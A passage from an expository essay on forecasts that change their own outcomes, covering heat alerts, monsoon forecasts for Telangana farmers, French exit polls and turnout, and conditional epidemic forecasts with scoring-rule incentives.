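European governments combine heat alerts with other measures, such as visits to vulnerable people. *The effectiveness of heat prevention plans in reducing heat-related mortality across Europe* (Urban, Huber and colleagues, 2025) compares death rates before and after such plans began in 102 places in 14 countries, allowing for regional trends. The plans were associated with 25.2 percent fewer deaths from extreme heat. Plans in Sweden, Finland, Czechia and Poland consisted of alerts without follow-up measures, and there was no significant difference between more and less developed plans.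 This is weak evidence that alerts alone reduce deaths, because a real difference between plans could have gone undetected.

Some researchers now forecast heat deaths directly. *Heat-related mortality in Europe during 2024 and health emergency forecasting* (2025) covers 654 regions in 32 countries, and E&E News' *Scientists unveil better way to predict heat deaths* describes another system, intended to help local authorities issue better alerts. If the alerts work, fewer people will die than forecast. Researchers can avoid this effect by testing a system on past summers, because nobody could have acted on a forecast computed afterwards. Once authorities start using the system, if it forecasts 300 deaths and 200 people die, the forecast may have been too high, or it may have prompted action that saved 100 people.

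### Monsoon forecasts and harvests

In the Indian state of Telangana, farmers plant around the start of the summer monsoon in June, and an early monsoon generally means a better season. Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025), in *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments*, ran an experiment there in 2022 with about five farmers in each of 250 villages. They randomly assigned villages to an offer of a forecast, an offer of insurance, or neither. This is a direct intervention on the forecast, and random assignment means that any difference in rainfall between the groups is due to chance. The path they tested was

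forecast → expected start of the monsoon → land and crops → harvest ← rain.

The forecast came about 40 days ahead and predicted that the rains would start between June 11 and 19, pause, and become continuous after June 29. It proved correct. Before sharing it, the researchers asked farmers to distribute ten beans across two-week periods to show when they expected the monsoon. The forecast was for an average year, so it was bad news for farmers who expected early rain and good news for those who expected late rain.

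The third of farmers with the earliest expectations planted 0.48 hectares less than similar farmers without the forecast (22 percent of the average planted area). The third with the latest expectations planted about 21 percent more, although the evidence for this increase alone is weaker (p = 0.061). They also spent 31 percent more on seed, labor and other inputs, and were 17 percentage points more likely to grow a cash crop. Farmers in the middle third hardly changed anything. The average effect on planting across all farmers was close to zero, so a study that measured only average planted area could have missed that the forecast changed many farmers' plans.

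The effect on harvests is less certain. Farmers who had expected early rain harvested 25 percent less. Those who had expected late rain harvested 22 percent more, but that difference could be due to chance. Floods in July destroyed crops in many villages, and farmers who had planted more had more to lose. Among farmers who reported no flood losses, those who had expected late rain harvested 57 percent more than similar farmers who did not get the forecast. The researchers had not planned this last comparison.

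The experiment compared one forecast with none, so it did not directly test how farmers would respond to different forecasts. Differences in farmers' expectations provide some indirect evidence, because the same forecast made some farmers more hopeful and others less so. But farmers who expected early rain also tended to own more land, and they may have differed in other ways that affected their response.

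Farmers chose their land and crops before they could know whether the forecast was right, so an incorrect forecast with the same wording and record would have changed the planted area just as much. Its effect on the harvest would have been different. Monsoon forecasts sometimes fail. On May 15, 2026, India's weather agency predicted that the monsoon would reach the southern state of Kerala by May 26, five days early. *When the rains miss 'Ashar'* (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, 2026) describes the delay and erratic June rains that followed, which left small farmers less time to sow.

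AI weather models have made local monsoon forecasts much more widely available. In 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent weekly forecasts to 38 million farmers in 13 states. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which combines two AI models with a statistical model of what a farmer would expect without a forecast. That year its probabilities were about 20 percent better, on a standard accuracy score, than those based only on the monsoon's past starting dates. The score does not measure how much the farmers' planting or harvests changed. *How AI Weather Forecasts Are Transforming Farming In Telangana* (Kulkarni, 2026) reports a World Bank finding that AI forecasts saved small farmers in the state up to $560, though the typical farmer may have saved much less.

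The statistical model in the Indian system helps describe what farmers would expect if no forecast were published. A farmer without a forecast still knows whether the rains have started. In one region, past onset dates alone imply a 9 percent chance that the monsoon will start in the week after June 26. If it has not started by June 26, the chance rises to 42 percent. Comparing a forecast with the 9 percent figure would exaggerate what farmers learn from it, and therefore how much it could change their decisions.

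Aitken and colleagues argue that researchers should judge a forecast by whether farmers change their decisions, rather than by a single season's harvest. A farmer facing a risk of drought may buy hardy seed with a lower average yield and be better off for it. Decisions are also less exposed to chance events such as the Telangana floods. This supports measuring the effect early on the path in a causal graph, at the planted area, before rain and floods add variation.

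A forecast that reaches 38 million farmers may also affect targets that an experiment in 250 villages could not. If enough farmers plant more of a crop, its price may fall, as in the wheat example.

### Does publishing a forecast change the weather?

The graphs so far have omitted an arrow from the forecast to the weather, though strictly there is one. Publishing a forecast lights up screens, warms computers and sends some people indoors. Each of these disturbs the air slightly, and a different forecast would disturb it differently. In the 1960s the meteorologist Edward Lorenz showed that, in a simple model of the atmosphere, two nearly identical starting points can eventually lead to entirely different weather. A directed path therefore runs from any published forecast to the weather some weeks later, so no future weather is isolated on the strict criterion.

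The objection is correct about the path, but the weather's distribution need not change noticeably. A toy model shows the difference precisely. Let the state of the atmosphere be a number between 0 and 1. Every day the number doubles and any whole-number part is dropped, so 0.4 becomes 0.8 and then 0.6. It rains on days when the number is above 0.7. Suppose publishing forecast B instead of forecast A adds one billionth to today's number.

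The gap between the two possible futures doubles every day. It is about a millionth after ten days, too small to notice, and 0.54 after 29 days. If it rains on day 29 under one forecast, it stays dry under the other, because adding or subtracting 0.54 moves any number in the rainy range, 0.7 to 1, out of that range. It rains only if the forecaster published A in about 30 percent of cases, only if the forecaster published B in another 30 percent, and under neither forecast in about 40 percent. The choice of forecast therefore changes whether it rains that day in about 60 percent of cases.

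But nobody can measure today's number to a billionth. Suppose the best instruments can only narrow it to an interval one thousandth wide, in which every value is equally likely. Publishing B shifts the interval by a billionth. The old and new intervals overlap except for a sliver at each end, and each sliver contains one millionth of the probability.

Every starting value leads to either rain or no rain on day 29. The chance of rain is the share of starting values in the interval that lead to rain. Since the two intervals differ only in the slivers, the chances of rain under A and B can differ by at most one in a million. The same limit applies on every later day, because doubling makes individual futures diverge but cannot increase the share of starting values that lie in the slivers.

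In the real atmosphere, the gaps between weather stations leave far more uncertainty than a glowing screen adds. Lorenz similarly suggested, in the 1972 talk that made the butterfly effect famous, that tiny disturbances change the order in which tornadoes and other weather events occur, but not how often they occur.

P(Y | do(F)) stays practically the same across forecasts only relative to what real forecasters know. Someone who knew today's number exactly would give rain on day 29 a probability of either 0 or 1, and a different forecast could change it from one to the other.

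Disturbances that all push in the same direction need a separate check. A hotter forecast leads people to use more electricity, which ends up as heat. Suppose the heat from household electricity warms a city by one degree. A 0.14 percent increase in electricity use would then warm it by 0.0014 degrees, so the outcome sensitivity of the temperature would be about 0.0014. The effect could be much larger for more distant dates, because projections of the climate in 2100 influence policy on greenhouse gas emissions, and those emissions affect the temperature that year.

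### Three repairs to the criterion

Coarser variables can save the strict criterion. A tiny disturbance almost never changes tomorrow's high to the nearest degree, unless the temperature is very close to a rounding boundary, such as 24.5 degrees. Rounding no longer helps for weather a month away, because the disturbance can change even a coarse category, such as rain or sunshine. The variable then has to cover many occasions, such as the share of wet days over thirty Junes. It therefore can't forecast the particular events people most want to know about, such as rain on a wedding day. Coarse variables can also hide large responses. In the Telangana experiment, average planted area looked almost unaffected because increases and decreases offset each other.

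A second repair sets a threshold on outcome sensitivity. A target counts as practically isolated if no change of forecast, including publishing nothing, alters the probability of any outcome by more than a chosen amount t:

|P(Y in A | do(F = f)) − P(Y in A | do(F = g))| ≤ t for all forecasts f and g and every set of outcomes A.

With the threshold t set at one in a thousand, rain on day 29 of the toy model passes easily, and it is still a forecast of a particular day. But the graph alone is no longer enough to determine whether a target passes. Somebody has to choose t and estimate the effect, and even a small estimate may be too uncertain to settle the question. On hot days, the estimated effect of a forecast one degree too high was 0.002 deaths per 100,000, but the uncertainty extends to about 0.03, more than 1 percent of a normal day's deaths. A target can also pass because two large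 effects happen to cancel, and many effects that are each below the threshold can add up to one above it.

The third repair keeps the strict criterion but applies it only to facts that publication cannot physically affect. Yesterday's temperature and last year's harvest qualify, as do events so distant that light leaving at publication could not reach them in time. One example is the explosion of a star that becomes visible tomorrow but happened long ago. This repair needs no assumptions about people, air or the size of effects, but it excludes almost everything that people ordinarily call a forecast. Even next year's eclipse fails, because the forecast leads people to travel to see it, and the mass they move around the Earth changes the Moon's orbit by an immeasurably small amount. Counting the eclipse as isolated requires a threshold below which effects are ignored.

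## French exit polls: one forecast and several election targets

In a French presidential election, television channels announce an estimate of the result at 8 p.m. on Sunday, when the last polling stations on the mainland close. Until 2005, people in the overseas territories west of the mainland could still vote after that, because 8 p.m. in Paris is early afternoon in the Caribbean and morning in French Polynesia. They could find out who had almost certainly won before deciding whether to vote. Since a reform that year, these territories have voted on Saturday instead.

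Most people call the announcement an exit poll, but French pollsters base it on counted ballots rather than interviews with voters, according to The Connexion's *Why the 20:00 French election ‘result’ is very often right*. Many polling stations close before 8 p.m., so pollsters have time to collect early counts. The estimate is still a forecast, because the full count is unknown when it appears, but a very good one. In the second round in 2007, the main public channel estimated Nicolas Sarkozy's share at 53 percent, and he received 53.06 percent.

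### Turnout before and after the reform

Morton, Muller and colleagues (2015), in *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting*, used the reform to estimate how knowing the result affects voters. The path they studied was

8 p.m. estimate → western voters' beliefs about the result → western turnout and votes.

Turnout in the western territories could have changed after 2005 for many reasons, so they compared it with turnout in France's eastern territories, such as New Caledonia, which have always voted before the announcement. This method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in an unaffected group from the change in the affected one. Between the elections of 2002 and 2007, average turnout rose from 46 to 65 percent in the west and from 55 to 64 percent in the east:

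(65 − 46) − (64 − 55) = 10 percentage points.

Based on the unrounded numbers, turnout seems to have been about 11 percentage points lower when voters could learn the result in advance. This is probably because voting takes time, and people have less reason to vote if they hear that the election is already decided.

This comparison has only 36 observations (nine territories, two elections and two rounds in each), and the uncertainty range for its estimate is about 3 to 19 points. Morton and colleagues also analyzed all six presidential elections from 1981 to 2012 in all 105 French departments and territories, for a total of 1,260 observations. The estimates from this larger dataset range from 6 to 18 points, depending on how the model accounts for different turnout trends and whether it gives more weight to larger populations.

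The method assumes that turnout would have risen equally in the east and west without the reform. The 2002 election was an unusual starting point because the far-right candidate Jean-Marie Le Pen unexpectedly reached the second round. When the researchers excluded the first round of 2002, they still found an effect of 9 points in the comparison with the eastern territories, or 14 when weighted by population. They found no significant effect when they pretended that the reform had happened in 1994, or that it had applied to the eastern territories.

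Voting on a Saturday might affect turnout by itself. Parliamentary elections provide a check because they also moved to Saturday, but each district elects its own representative, so the mainland result does not determine who wins. In the comparison of nine territories, the estimated effect on parliamentary turnout was 4 points, but it was uncertain enough that it could have been as large as the presidential effect. In the larger sample, the estimate was between 1 and 3 points, indistinguishable from zero and clearly smaller than the 11-point presidential effect.

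Research on the United States has been less conclusive. In 1980, the broadcaster NBC declared Ronald Reagan the winner before polls closed in the western states, and studies disagree about whether this kept people there from voting. Unlike French presidential ballots, American ballots also include congressional and local contests, so people have a reason to vote even when they know who will be president.

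### A leak from Belgium

French law forbids the media to publish exit polls while mainland polling stations are open, but it doesn't bind foreign media. On May 7, 2017, French voters chose between Emmanuel Macron and Marine Le Pen. That afternoon, the Belgian broadcaster RTBF reported surveys that put Macron at 62 to 67 percent, according to Fortune (2017). DW's live coverage, *Macron defeats Le Pen*, mentioned the RTBF report more than two hours before voting ended in most of France.

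The 2022 working paper *Exit polls and voter turnout in the 2017 French elections* estimated that turnout fell by 3 to 4 points after this leak. It also noted similar trends in earlier elections, so some of the fall may have had other causes. The published version (Grillo and Raiber, 2024) compared the change in late-day turnout between the first and second rounds in 2017 with the same change in 2022, which reduced the estimate to 1.1 points. The effect was stronger near the Belgian border, as one would expect if Belgian reports caused it.

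The comparison with 2022 may underestimate the effect of the 2017 leak. Strauss reported for Reuters that RTBF and the newspaper La Libre published early figures in 2022 as well, with Macron at 55 to 58 percent. If those figures also kept people at home, the effect of the 2017 leak was larger than 1.1 points.

How much a forecast changes turnout depends on how many people who can still vote see it and believe it, so an effect of about 1 point on the mainland is compatible with one of 11 points overseas. On the mainland, many voters had already voted when the report appeared, others never saw it, and its figures came from unnamed pollsters. In French Polynesia, almost everyone could learn the result from French television before voting.

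### Did the announcement change how people voted?

The turnout estimates compare publishing a forecast with publishing none. To find out whether the forecast's content mattered, Morton and colleagues examined how the leading candidate's margin in the rest of France related to their margin in the western territories. Before the reform, each additional point of lead in the rest of France went with 1.2 additional points in the west. This alone is not evidence that the forecast influenced votes, because a popular candidate tends to do well in both places. After the reform, there was no path from the announcement to western votes, so the relationship could only reflect common causes. Each additional point of lead in the rest of France then went with 4.0 fewer points in the west.

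Morton and colleagues interpret the difference of 5.2 as a bandwagon effect, meaning that people were more likely to vote for a candidate they expected to win. Their data can't separate people who switched to the leader from supporters who would otherwise have stayed at home.

The size of this effect is hard to believe. Taken literally, the estimate implies that raising the announced lead by 6 points would raise the leader's margin in the west by 31 points. The estimate for the period after the reform comes from only four rounds of voting, with national leads between about 1.5 and 6 points. Sarkozy, a conservative, led in both rounds in 2007, and the Socialist François Hollande led by smaller margins in 2012. If western voters preferred Hollande, that alone would produce a negative relationship between the national lead and the leader's margin in the west. That relationship would be a poor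 guide to how they would have voted in earlier elections without the announcement.

Grillo and Raiber found some evidence of an effect in the opposite direction in the 2017 election, where support for the underdog may have reduced Macron's lead by up to one point. The evidence that announcing a winner lowers turnout is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it helps or hurts the winner.

### Four targets for the same forecast

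The 8 p.m. estimate bears on at least four targets, and the reform changed the causal graph for three of them.

| Target | Before the reform | Since the reform |
|---|---|---|
| Mainland votes | Isolated | Isolated |
| Turnout in the western territories | Path through voters who had heard the result | Isolated |
| Vote shares in the western territories | Path through the same voters | Isolated |
| National winner | Path through western votes, but too few to matter | Isolated |

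Mainland votes are isolated because everyone on the mainland has voted by 8 p.m. The RTBF report is a separate, earlier forecast that does have a causal path to the mainland votes cast in the last few hours.

Voters in the western territories could not have changed who became president in any second round from 1981 to 2012, however they reacted to the announcement. They make up only about 1.5 percent of French voters, and the winner's lead in the rest of France was always larger than the number of registered voters in the west. In 1981, for example, the lead was about 1.25 million votes and the west had 470,000 registered voters. The graph still needs a path from the announcement to the winner, because western votes could decide a closer election. But anyone who knows the mainland votes can work out that the path has no effect in these elections. In Kopec's imagined election, by contrast,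 the ten remaining voters can overturn a lead of nine.

First rounds can be closer because the contest that matters is for second place. In 2002, Le Pen was 254,000 votes ahead of Lionel Jospin outside the western territories, which had 756,000 registered voters. At that year's average western turnout of about 46 percent, Jospin would have needed to beat Le Pen there by roughly 73 percentage points to overtake him, which was very unlikely but not impossible on these numbers alone.

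The reform isolated western turnout and vote shares from the 8 p.m. estimate only by changing the order of the vote and the estimate; elections remained as human and political as before. Governments can do this by holding the vote before the forecast appears or by delaying the forecast until everyone has voted. Morton and colleagues cite a survey of 66 countries, in which 41 of the 59 that allow exit polls during an election prohibit publishing the results until all voting has ended.

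### Votes cast before an exit poll appears

Early voters can be influenced by the expectation that a pollster will publish a number, but not by the number itself, because it is published after they vote.

On June 7, 2009, Danes voted on whether a first-born daughter should inherit the throne ahead of her younger brothers. To pass, the proposal needed a majority and yes votes from at least 40 percent of eligible voters. That afternoon, the television channel TV2 published an exit poll predicting that only 37.9 percent would vote yes. Turnout then rose considerably, and the final figure was 45.1 percent. Some commentators concluded that the exit poll had saved the proposal.

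Andersen and Jensen (2010), in *Exit Polls and Voter Turnout*, argue that this does not follow. They describe a wait-and-see effect, in which people who know that an exit poll is coming may wait to see whether their vote is needed. The poll is then partly responsible for the low turnout before it appears, and some of those who vote afterwards would have voted even if no poll had been planned. There is also an opposite, first-mover effect, in which some people may vote early to make the exit poll look promising enough to bring out others.

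They illustrate the problem with a model of three voters who all want a proposal to pass, when it needs two votes. Passing is worth 1 to each voter. Suppose each has a private cost of voting that is equally likely to be anything from −1/3, for someone who enjoys voting, to 4/3. Without an exit poll, each person votes if the cost is below 0.5, which is true half the time. A person's vote decides the result when exactly one of the other two votes, and the chance of this is

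2 × ½ × ½ = 0.5.

Voting is therefore just worthwhile at a cost of 0.5.

Now suppose an exit poll will reveal all the early votes. With these costs, Andersen and Jensen's equations have a solution in which people vote early if their cost is below about 0.36. If the exit poll reveals exactly one vote, each of the others votes late if their cost is below about 0.68. If it reveals none, nobody with a positive cost votes late, because nobody expects anyone else to.

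Let the three costs be 0.2, 0.45 and 0.9. The first person votes early. The second waits, learns from the exit poll that one more vote is needed, and votes late. The third stays at home. The proposal passes. It would also have passed without a poll, since the first two people's costs are below 0.5 and both would have voted. An observer might still think that the proposal passed because of the poll, since the deciding vote was cast after it.

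If the first person's cost is 0.4 instead of 0.2, the exit poll causes the proposal to fail. The two people who would have voted without a poll both wait, the poll shows no votes, and neither votes late.

The model is far too small to show what happened in Denmark, but it shows that the rise in turnout after the exit poll was weak evidence. The commentators in effect compared evening turnout with afternoon turnout, when they needed to compare turnout in a referendum that had an exit poll with turnout in one where nobody expected a poll.

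The causal graph therefore needs a separate variable for the policy of publishing exit polls:

publication policy → expectation of a poll → early votes → exit poll → late votes.

Early votes are isolated from the published number because they are cast before it appears, but the policy of publishing one can still affect them, since people who expect a number may vote differently. The same is true of a manager's September sales when the manager expects analysts' estimates in October.

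The French estimate of 11 points also measures the effect of a policy. Before the reform, people in the Caribbean could vote in the morning or wait until about 2 p.m., when the result arrived from Paris. The study compares elections with and without this choice, so its estimate includes any effect of waiting. The Saturday vote removed that effect too, because voters had no reason to wait for an announcement that came after the polls closed.

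### Forecasts that remain correct after publication

A forecaster who cannot isolate a target may still hope to predict it correctly. *Reflexive Prediction* describes an apparent infinite regress that makes this difficult. If the forecaster adjusts the forecast to allow for people's reactions, people will react to the adjusted forecast, which will then need another adjustment, and so on.

In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, studying prices, and Herbert Simon, studying election forecasts, proved that a correct public forecast can exist even when publishing it changes the outcome. Let F be the published forecast of a candidate's vote share and R(F) the share the candidate receives as a result, both between 0 and 1. If R is continuous, meaning it has no sudden jumps, at least one forecast satisfies R(F) = F.

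For a single number, the proof needs only the intermediate value theorem, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain. The difference R(F) − F is at least 0 when F is 0, because no vote share is below 0, and at most 0 when F is 1, because no vote share is above 1. If the difference is continuous, it must equal 0 for some F from 0 to 1, and that forecast is correct.

For example, suppose that

R(F) = 0.4 + 0.2 × F.

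This is a bandwagon effect with an outcome sensitivity of 0.2. If the forecaster publishes 0.40, the candidate gets 0.48. Publishing 0.48 instead would lead to 0.496, and publishing 0.496 would lead to 0.4992. Each error is a fifth of the previous one, so the successive forecasts approach 0.50. A forecaster who knows R can publish 0.50 immediately, which is correct because 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.50.

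Repeatedly correcting a forecast does not always bring it closer to the right answer. In the wheat market where the price is $10 minus the forecast, the corrected forecasts alternate between $4 and $6 forever, although a forecast of $5 would be correct. A forecaster therefore needs to know how people will react. In the French elections, even the direction of the forecast's effect on vote shares is uncertain.

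R may also be discontinuous. If a forecast just below 40 percent had brought many Danes to the polls and a forecast just above it had kept them at home, R would have jumped at 40 percent, possibly past the only forecast that could have been correct. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, also found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

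### Random forecasts

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that a forecaster who chooses forecasts partly at random does not need continuity. The aim is calibration, which means that events given a 70 percent chance should happen 70 percent of the time.

In Perdomo's example, an event's probability is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 0.5 or lower, and one point below it otherwise. No single forecast is correct. But suppose the forecaster tosses a coin and publishes either 0.500 or 0.501:

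P(event | do(F = 0.500)) = 0.510
P(event | do(F = 0.501)) = 0.491.

The average forecast and the average probability of the event are both 0.5005, but each forecast is wrong by one point when judged separately. The forecaster can make the two forecasts as close as desired, and then no test that treats nearly identical forecasts nearly identically can detect the errors.

Perdomo also proves a general version for forecasts about individuals, without assuming that outcomes respond continuously to forecasts. The proof uses existing algorithms that keep forecasts calibrated over many rounds, even against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. People's reactions to a forecast cannot be harder to handle than such an opponent. After n rounds, the forecaster has n forecasting rules and picks one at random for each new case. For many common sets of tests, the calibration error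 shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

These forecasts can be calibrated and still be almost useless. In the example, the forecaster publishes nearly the same number every time, which explains none of the variation in whether the event happens. The average squared error is about 0.25, the same as for always forecasting a 50 percent chance of heads for a fair coin. If the forecaster published 0 every time, the event would happen only 1 percent of the time and the average squared error would be 0.01. Publishing 1 every time would give the same error. If the event is a candidate's victory, a pollster could be much more accurate by using the forecast to determine who wins.

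### Accuracy is not evidence of isolation

Perdomo points out that someone looking at the outcomes of forecasts calibrated in this way might think the forecasts had no influence. The same problem arises without any randomness. Suppose one candidate's vote share is 0.4 + 0.2 × F, while a candidate in a different election gets 0.50 whatever anyone publishes. A forecaster who publishes 0.50 in both elections is exactly right both times, but only the second target is isolated. Publishing 0.40 in both would reveal the difference, because the first candidate would get 0.48 and the second would still get 0.50.

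A wrong forecast is not evidence of influence either. TV2's exit poll was 7 points too low, possibly because publishing it led more people to vote, because many people had been waiting for it, or because the pollsters misjudged how many people would vote in the evening.

The French announcements were about equally accurate before and after the reform. In the second round, the estimate of the winner's share was off by 0.11 percentage points in 2002 and by 0.06 in 2007. Only the 2002 announcement could affect people who had yet to vote, but there were too few of them to noticeably change the national result. The national forecast could therefore be almost perfect even while it kept many people in the western territories from voting.

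## Epidemic forecasts: removing the path by conditioning on the response

The French government isolated the western votes from the 8 p.m. estimate by rescheduling the vote. An epidemic can't be rescheduled, and health officials need forecasts early enough to act on them. A forecaster can instead change the target by conditioning on the response. Boeken and colleagues work out when this succeeds, starting with the example of a COVID-19 case forecast that leads officials to order social distancing.

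Let Y be 1 if many cases follow and 0 if few do. Let A be 1 if officials order distancing and 0 if they don't. The forecast F is the published probability of many cases. In a deliberately simple version, officials order distancing whenever F is above one half, and distancing always prevents the outbreak:

A = 1 if F > ½, and 0 otherwise
Y = 1 − A.

If the forecaster publishes 0.9, officials order distancing and few people fall ill, so the correct forecast would have been 0. If the forecaster publishes 0, officials do nothing and the outbreak occurs, so the correct forecast would have been 1. Publishing any other number also leads to an outcome that makes that number wrong, so no forecast is correct.

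Now suppose the forecaster publishes two numbers: F₀, the probability of many cases if there is no order, and F₁, the probability if there is one. The path is

published forecast → distancing order → cases.

Many cases are certain without a distancing order and impossible with one, whatever anyone has published. The forecasts F₀ = 1 (without an order) and F₁ = 0 (with one) are therefore both correct. Officials who want few cases compare the two numbers and order distancing, and few cases follow. The published pair still affects the number of cases, but that effect no longer makes the forecast false.

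### Forecast-invariance and Theorem 1

A conditional target, Y given A, is forecast-invariant if its distribution is the same whatever the forecast:

P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A).

F now stands for the whole set of published distributions, one for each value of A. Boeken and colleagues call such a forecast observationally correct if it is right for every value of A that can occur after publication, counterfactually correct if it is right for the values that cannot occur, and correct if it is both.

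Their Theorem 1 is about what someone can conclude from the causal graph alone, without knowing the size or shape of any effect. For a given graph, these four statements are either all true or all false:

1. Under every set of mechanisms compatible with the graph, there is an observationally correct forecast of Y given A.
2. Under every such set, there is a correct forecast of Y given A.
3. Under every such set, Y given A is forecast-invariant.
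4. F and Y are d-separated given A.

If F and Y are d-separated given A, changing F cannot change the distribution of Y given A, so the target is forecast-invariant. The forecaster can publish that distribution and be correct.

Without d-separation, there is no such guarantee. The proof assumes that A and Y have no hidden common cause, so any open route must be a directed path from F to Y that avoids A. The graph allows any mechanism along this path, including one that makes every forecast wrong for some value of A. Let P₀ and P₁ be two different distributions, and let every value of A be possible whatever the forecast. Let Y follow P₀ if the forecaster publishes P₁ for at least one value of A, and P₁ otherwise. A forecaster who publishes P₁ for some value of A is wrong for that value, because Y follows P₀. A forecaster who never publishes P₁ is wrong for every value, because Y follows P₁.

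### Conditioning on nothing

The isolation criterion is the special case in which the forecaster conditions on nothing. Intervening on the forecast F removes the arrows into it, so every remaining path from F starts with an arrow pointing away from it. Such a path is either blocked by a collider or directed all the way to its end. In the graph without arrows into F, d-separation given nothing is therefore the same as isolation, and the graph alone guarantees a correct unconditional forecast exactly when the target is isolated. Coinbase's revenue, for example, was isolated from the October odds but not d-separated from them in the original graph, because of the fork through trading volume. Intervening on the odds removes that fork.

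Real epidemic forecasts depend on current case counts, which also affect future cases. Boeken and colleagues extend the theorem to such forecasts by intervening on the rule that turns data into a forecast and by adding the data to the conditions.

Theorem 1 is consistent with the 1954 result that a correct public forecast exists if the outcome responds to it continuously, because Theorem 1 covers every mechanism the graph permits, including those with jumps. The officials' response jumps at one half. If they instead ordered distancing with probability F, the chance of many cases would be 1 − F, and a forecast of 0.5 would be correct. That forecast would be of little use, because officials would choose at random whether to order distancing, and the outbreak would happen half the time. The pair of conditional forecasts, 1 without distancing and 0 with it, is correct under either rule and shows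 officials that distancing works.

The forecaster also has to know how officials will react to find the forecast of 0.5, but not to make a conditional forecast. If the target is forecast-invariant, the distribution of Y given A is the same in data collected under an old forecast as in data collected under a new one. If every value of A also keeps occurring, a forecaster with enough data and a suitable model can learn the correct conditional forecast in one step, and publishing it does not make it out of date. In the wheat market, by contrast, each corrected forecast changed the price again.

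### A path around the order

Officials are not the only people who read forecasts. Someone who hears that cases will soar may cancel a party even if no order comes:

published forecast → private caution → cases.

This path avoids A. Suppose that without an order the chance of many cases is 0.9 − 0.5 × F₀. If the forecaster publishes 0.9, the chance falls to 0.45. A forecast of 0.6 would be correct, but only because 0.6 is a fixed point. Cases given no order are still a reflexive target, with an outcome sensitivity of −0.5.

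*SL-BiLEM* (2026) describes a related loop in which rising cases make people feel at risk, so they change their behavior and later cases fall. This loop breaks forecast-invariance only if people also react to the published forecast. If they react only to the cases around them, their caution is part of how the epidemic develops under a given policy, and the forecaster can include it in P(Y | A).

The forecaster can close the path by adding private caution to the conditions, since A may consist of several variables. The target might then be cases given no order and a fifth fewer contacts than usual. But contacts are harder to observe than orders, and officials can't choose them directly. Modelers also know little about this part of the graph. *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model* (2026) points out that different assumptions about behavior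 can fit the same data about equally well and still imply different epidemics. It cites a 2024 review of COVID-19 models in which behavior responds to the epidemic. Of the studies reviewed, 68 percent fitted their models to observed data, but only 25 percent compared forecasts with what happened.

### A hidden common cause

Conditioning can also open a route that was closed. Suppose a new variant is dangerous half the time, and officials learn whether it is from confidential hospital reports. The variant then affects both the order and the cases, which makes the order a collider:

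published forecast → order ← variant → cases.

Suppose a dangerous variant and a mild one are equally likely, and the chance of many cases under a distancing order is 60 percent with the dangerous variant and 20 percent with the mild one. After an alarming forecast, officials order distancing whatever the hospitals report, so the chance of many cases given an order is 40 percent. After a reassuring forecast, they order distancing only if the variant is dangerous, so the chance given an order is 60 percent. The forecast affects cases only through the order, yet the distribution of cases given an order depends on the forecast.

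If the hospital reports became public, the forecaster could add the variant to the conditions. Another option is to forecast P(Y | do(A = 1)), the chance of many cases if somebody imposed an order regardless of the variant. This chance is 40 percent whatever the forecast is. However, outcomes after real orders would not fairly test this forecast, because officials may have issued those orders in response to the hospital reports.

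### Conditions that never occur

Even a forecast-invariant target can be impossible to check. In the stylized case, officials always order distancing after the correct forecast, so nobody finds out what would have happened without an order. A forecaster who published F₀ = 0.6 instead of 1 would have led officials to the same decision and been right about everything that followed, even though the forecast of what would happen without an order was wrong.

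This gives forecasters an opportunity to mislead. Clients often judge them by a scoring rule, a formula that scores a forecast against the outcome. The Brier score, for example, is minus the squared difference between the published probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the forecast cannot affect the target, the forecaster gets the best expected score by publishing the true probability.

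Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from Othman and Sandholm's work of 2010 in which this no longer holds. In an epidemic version, officials can close either schools or restaurants. Closing schools has a 50 percent chance of containing the outbreak, and closing restaurants has a 25 percent chance. Officials choose whichever has the higher forecast. A forecaster who publishes the true numbers sees them close schools, and the expected score is −0.25. Suppose the forecaster instead publishes 0.20 for schools and 0.25 for restaurants. Officials close restaurants, and the expected score is

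−(0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25²) ≈ −0.19.

The forecaster gains because an event with a 25 percent chance is easier to predict than one with a 50 percent chance, but the chance of containing the outbreak is halved. The records show no error because the forecast for restaurants is exactly right and nobody tests the forecast for schools.

Under other decision rules, even the forecast people can check may be wrong. Suppose officials close restaurants only if the forecast for schools is at most 0.40 and the forecast for restaurants is at least 0.40. The forecaster then does best by publishing 0.40 for restaurants, which has an expected score of −0.21. Adding some randomness to the decision does not solve the problem. If officials decide by coin toss a third of the time, honest forecasts score about −0.24, while publishing 0.40 for both policies scores about −0.22.

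Theorem 2 generalizes this to every scoring rule under which a somewhat wrong forecast of an easy case can score better than a perfect forecast of a hard one. For any such rule, officials could react in a way that rewards the forecaster for being wrong about a policy that can occur. This is true even if the target is forecast-invariant and every policy always has some chance of being chosen.

### Two remedies

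One remedy is to reward the forecaster according to how good the outcome is. If the reward is 1 when the outbreak is contained and 0 when it isn't, the honest forecast receives 0.50 on average and the misleading one receives 0.25. Honesty is optimal in general only if officials always choose the policy with the best expected result according to the forecast and the target is forecast-invariant.

This payment rewards good decisions but not accuracy. A forecaster who publishes 0.90 for schools and 0.10 for restaurants also earns 0.50, because officials make the same choice. The client can correct this by adding a small multiple of an ordinary score that runs from 0 to 1. The multiplier must be smaller than the difference in expected value between any two policies, here 0.25, so that greater accuracy can never make up for a worse policy. With a multiplier of 0.2, and one minus the squared error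 as the ordinary score, the honest forecast earns

0.50 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.65.

Publishing 0.90 for schools earns about 0.62, while steering officials to restaurants earns about 0.41. The client has to know in advance that the policies differ by more than the multiplier, but doesn't need to know which is better. The forecast for the policy that officials reject still goes unchecked.

The other remedy removes the advantage of easy cases. If the true probability is p and the forecast is f, the expected squared error is

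(p − f)² + p(1 − p).

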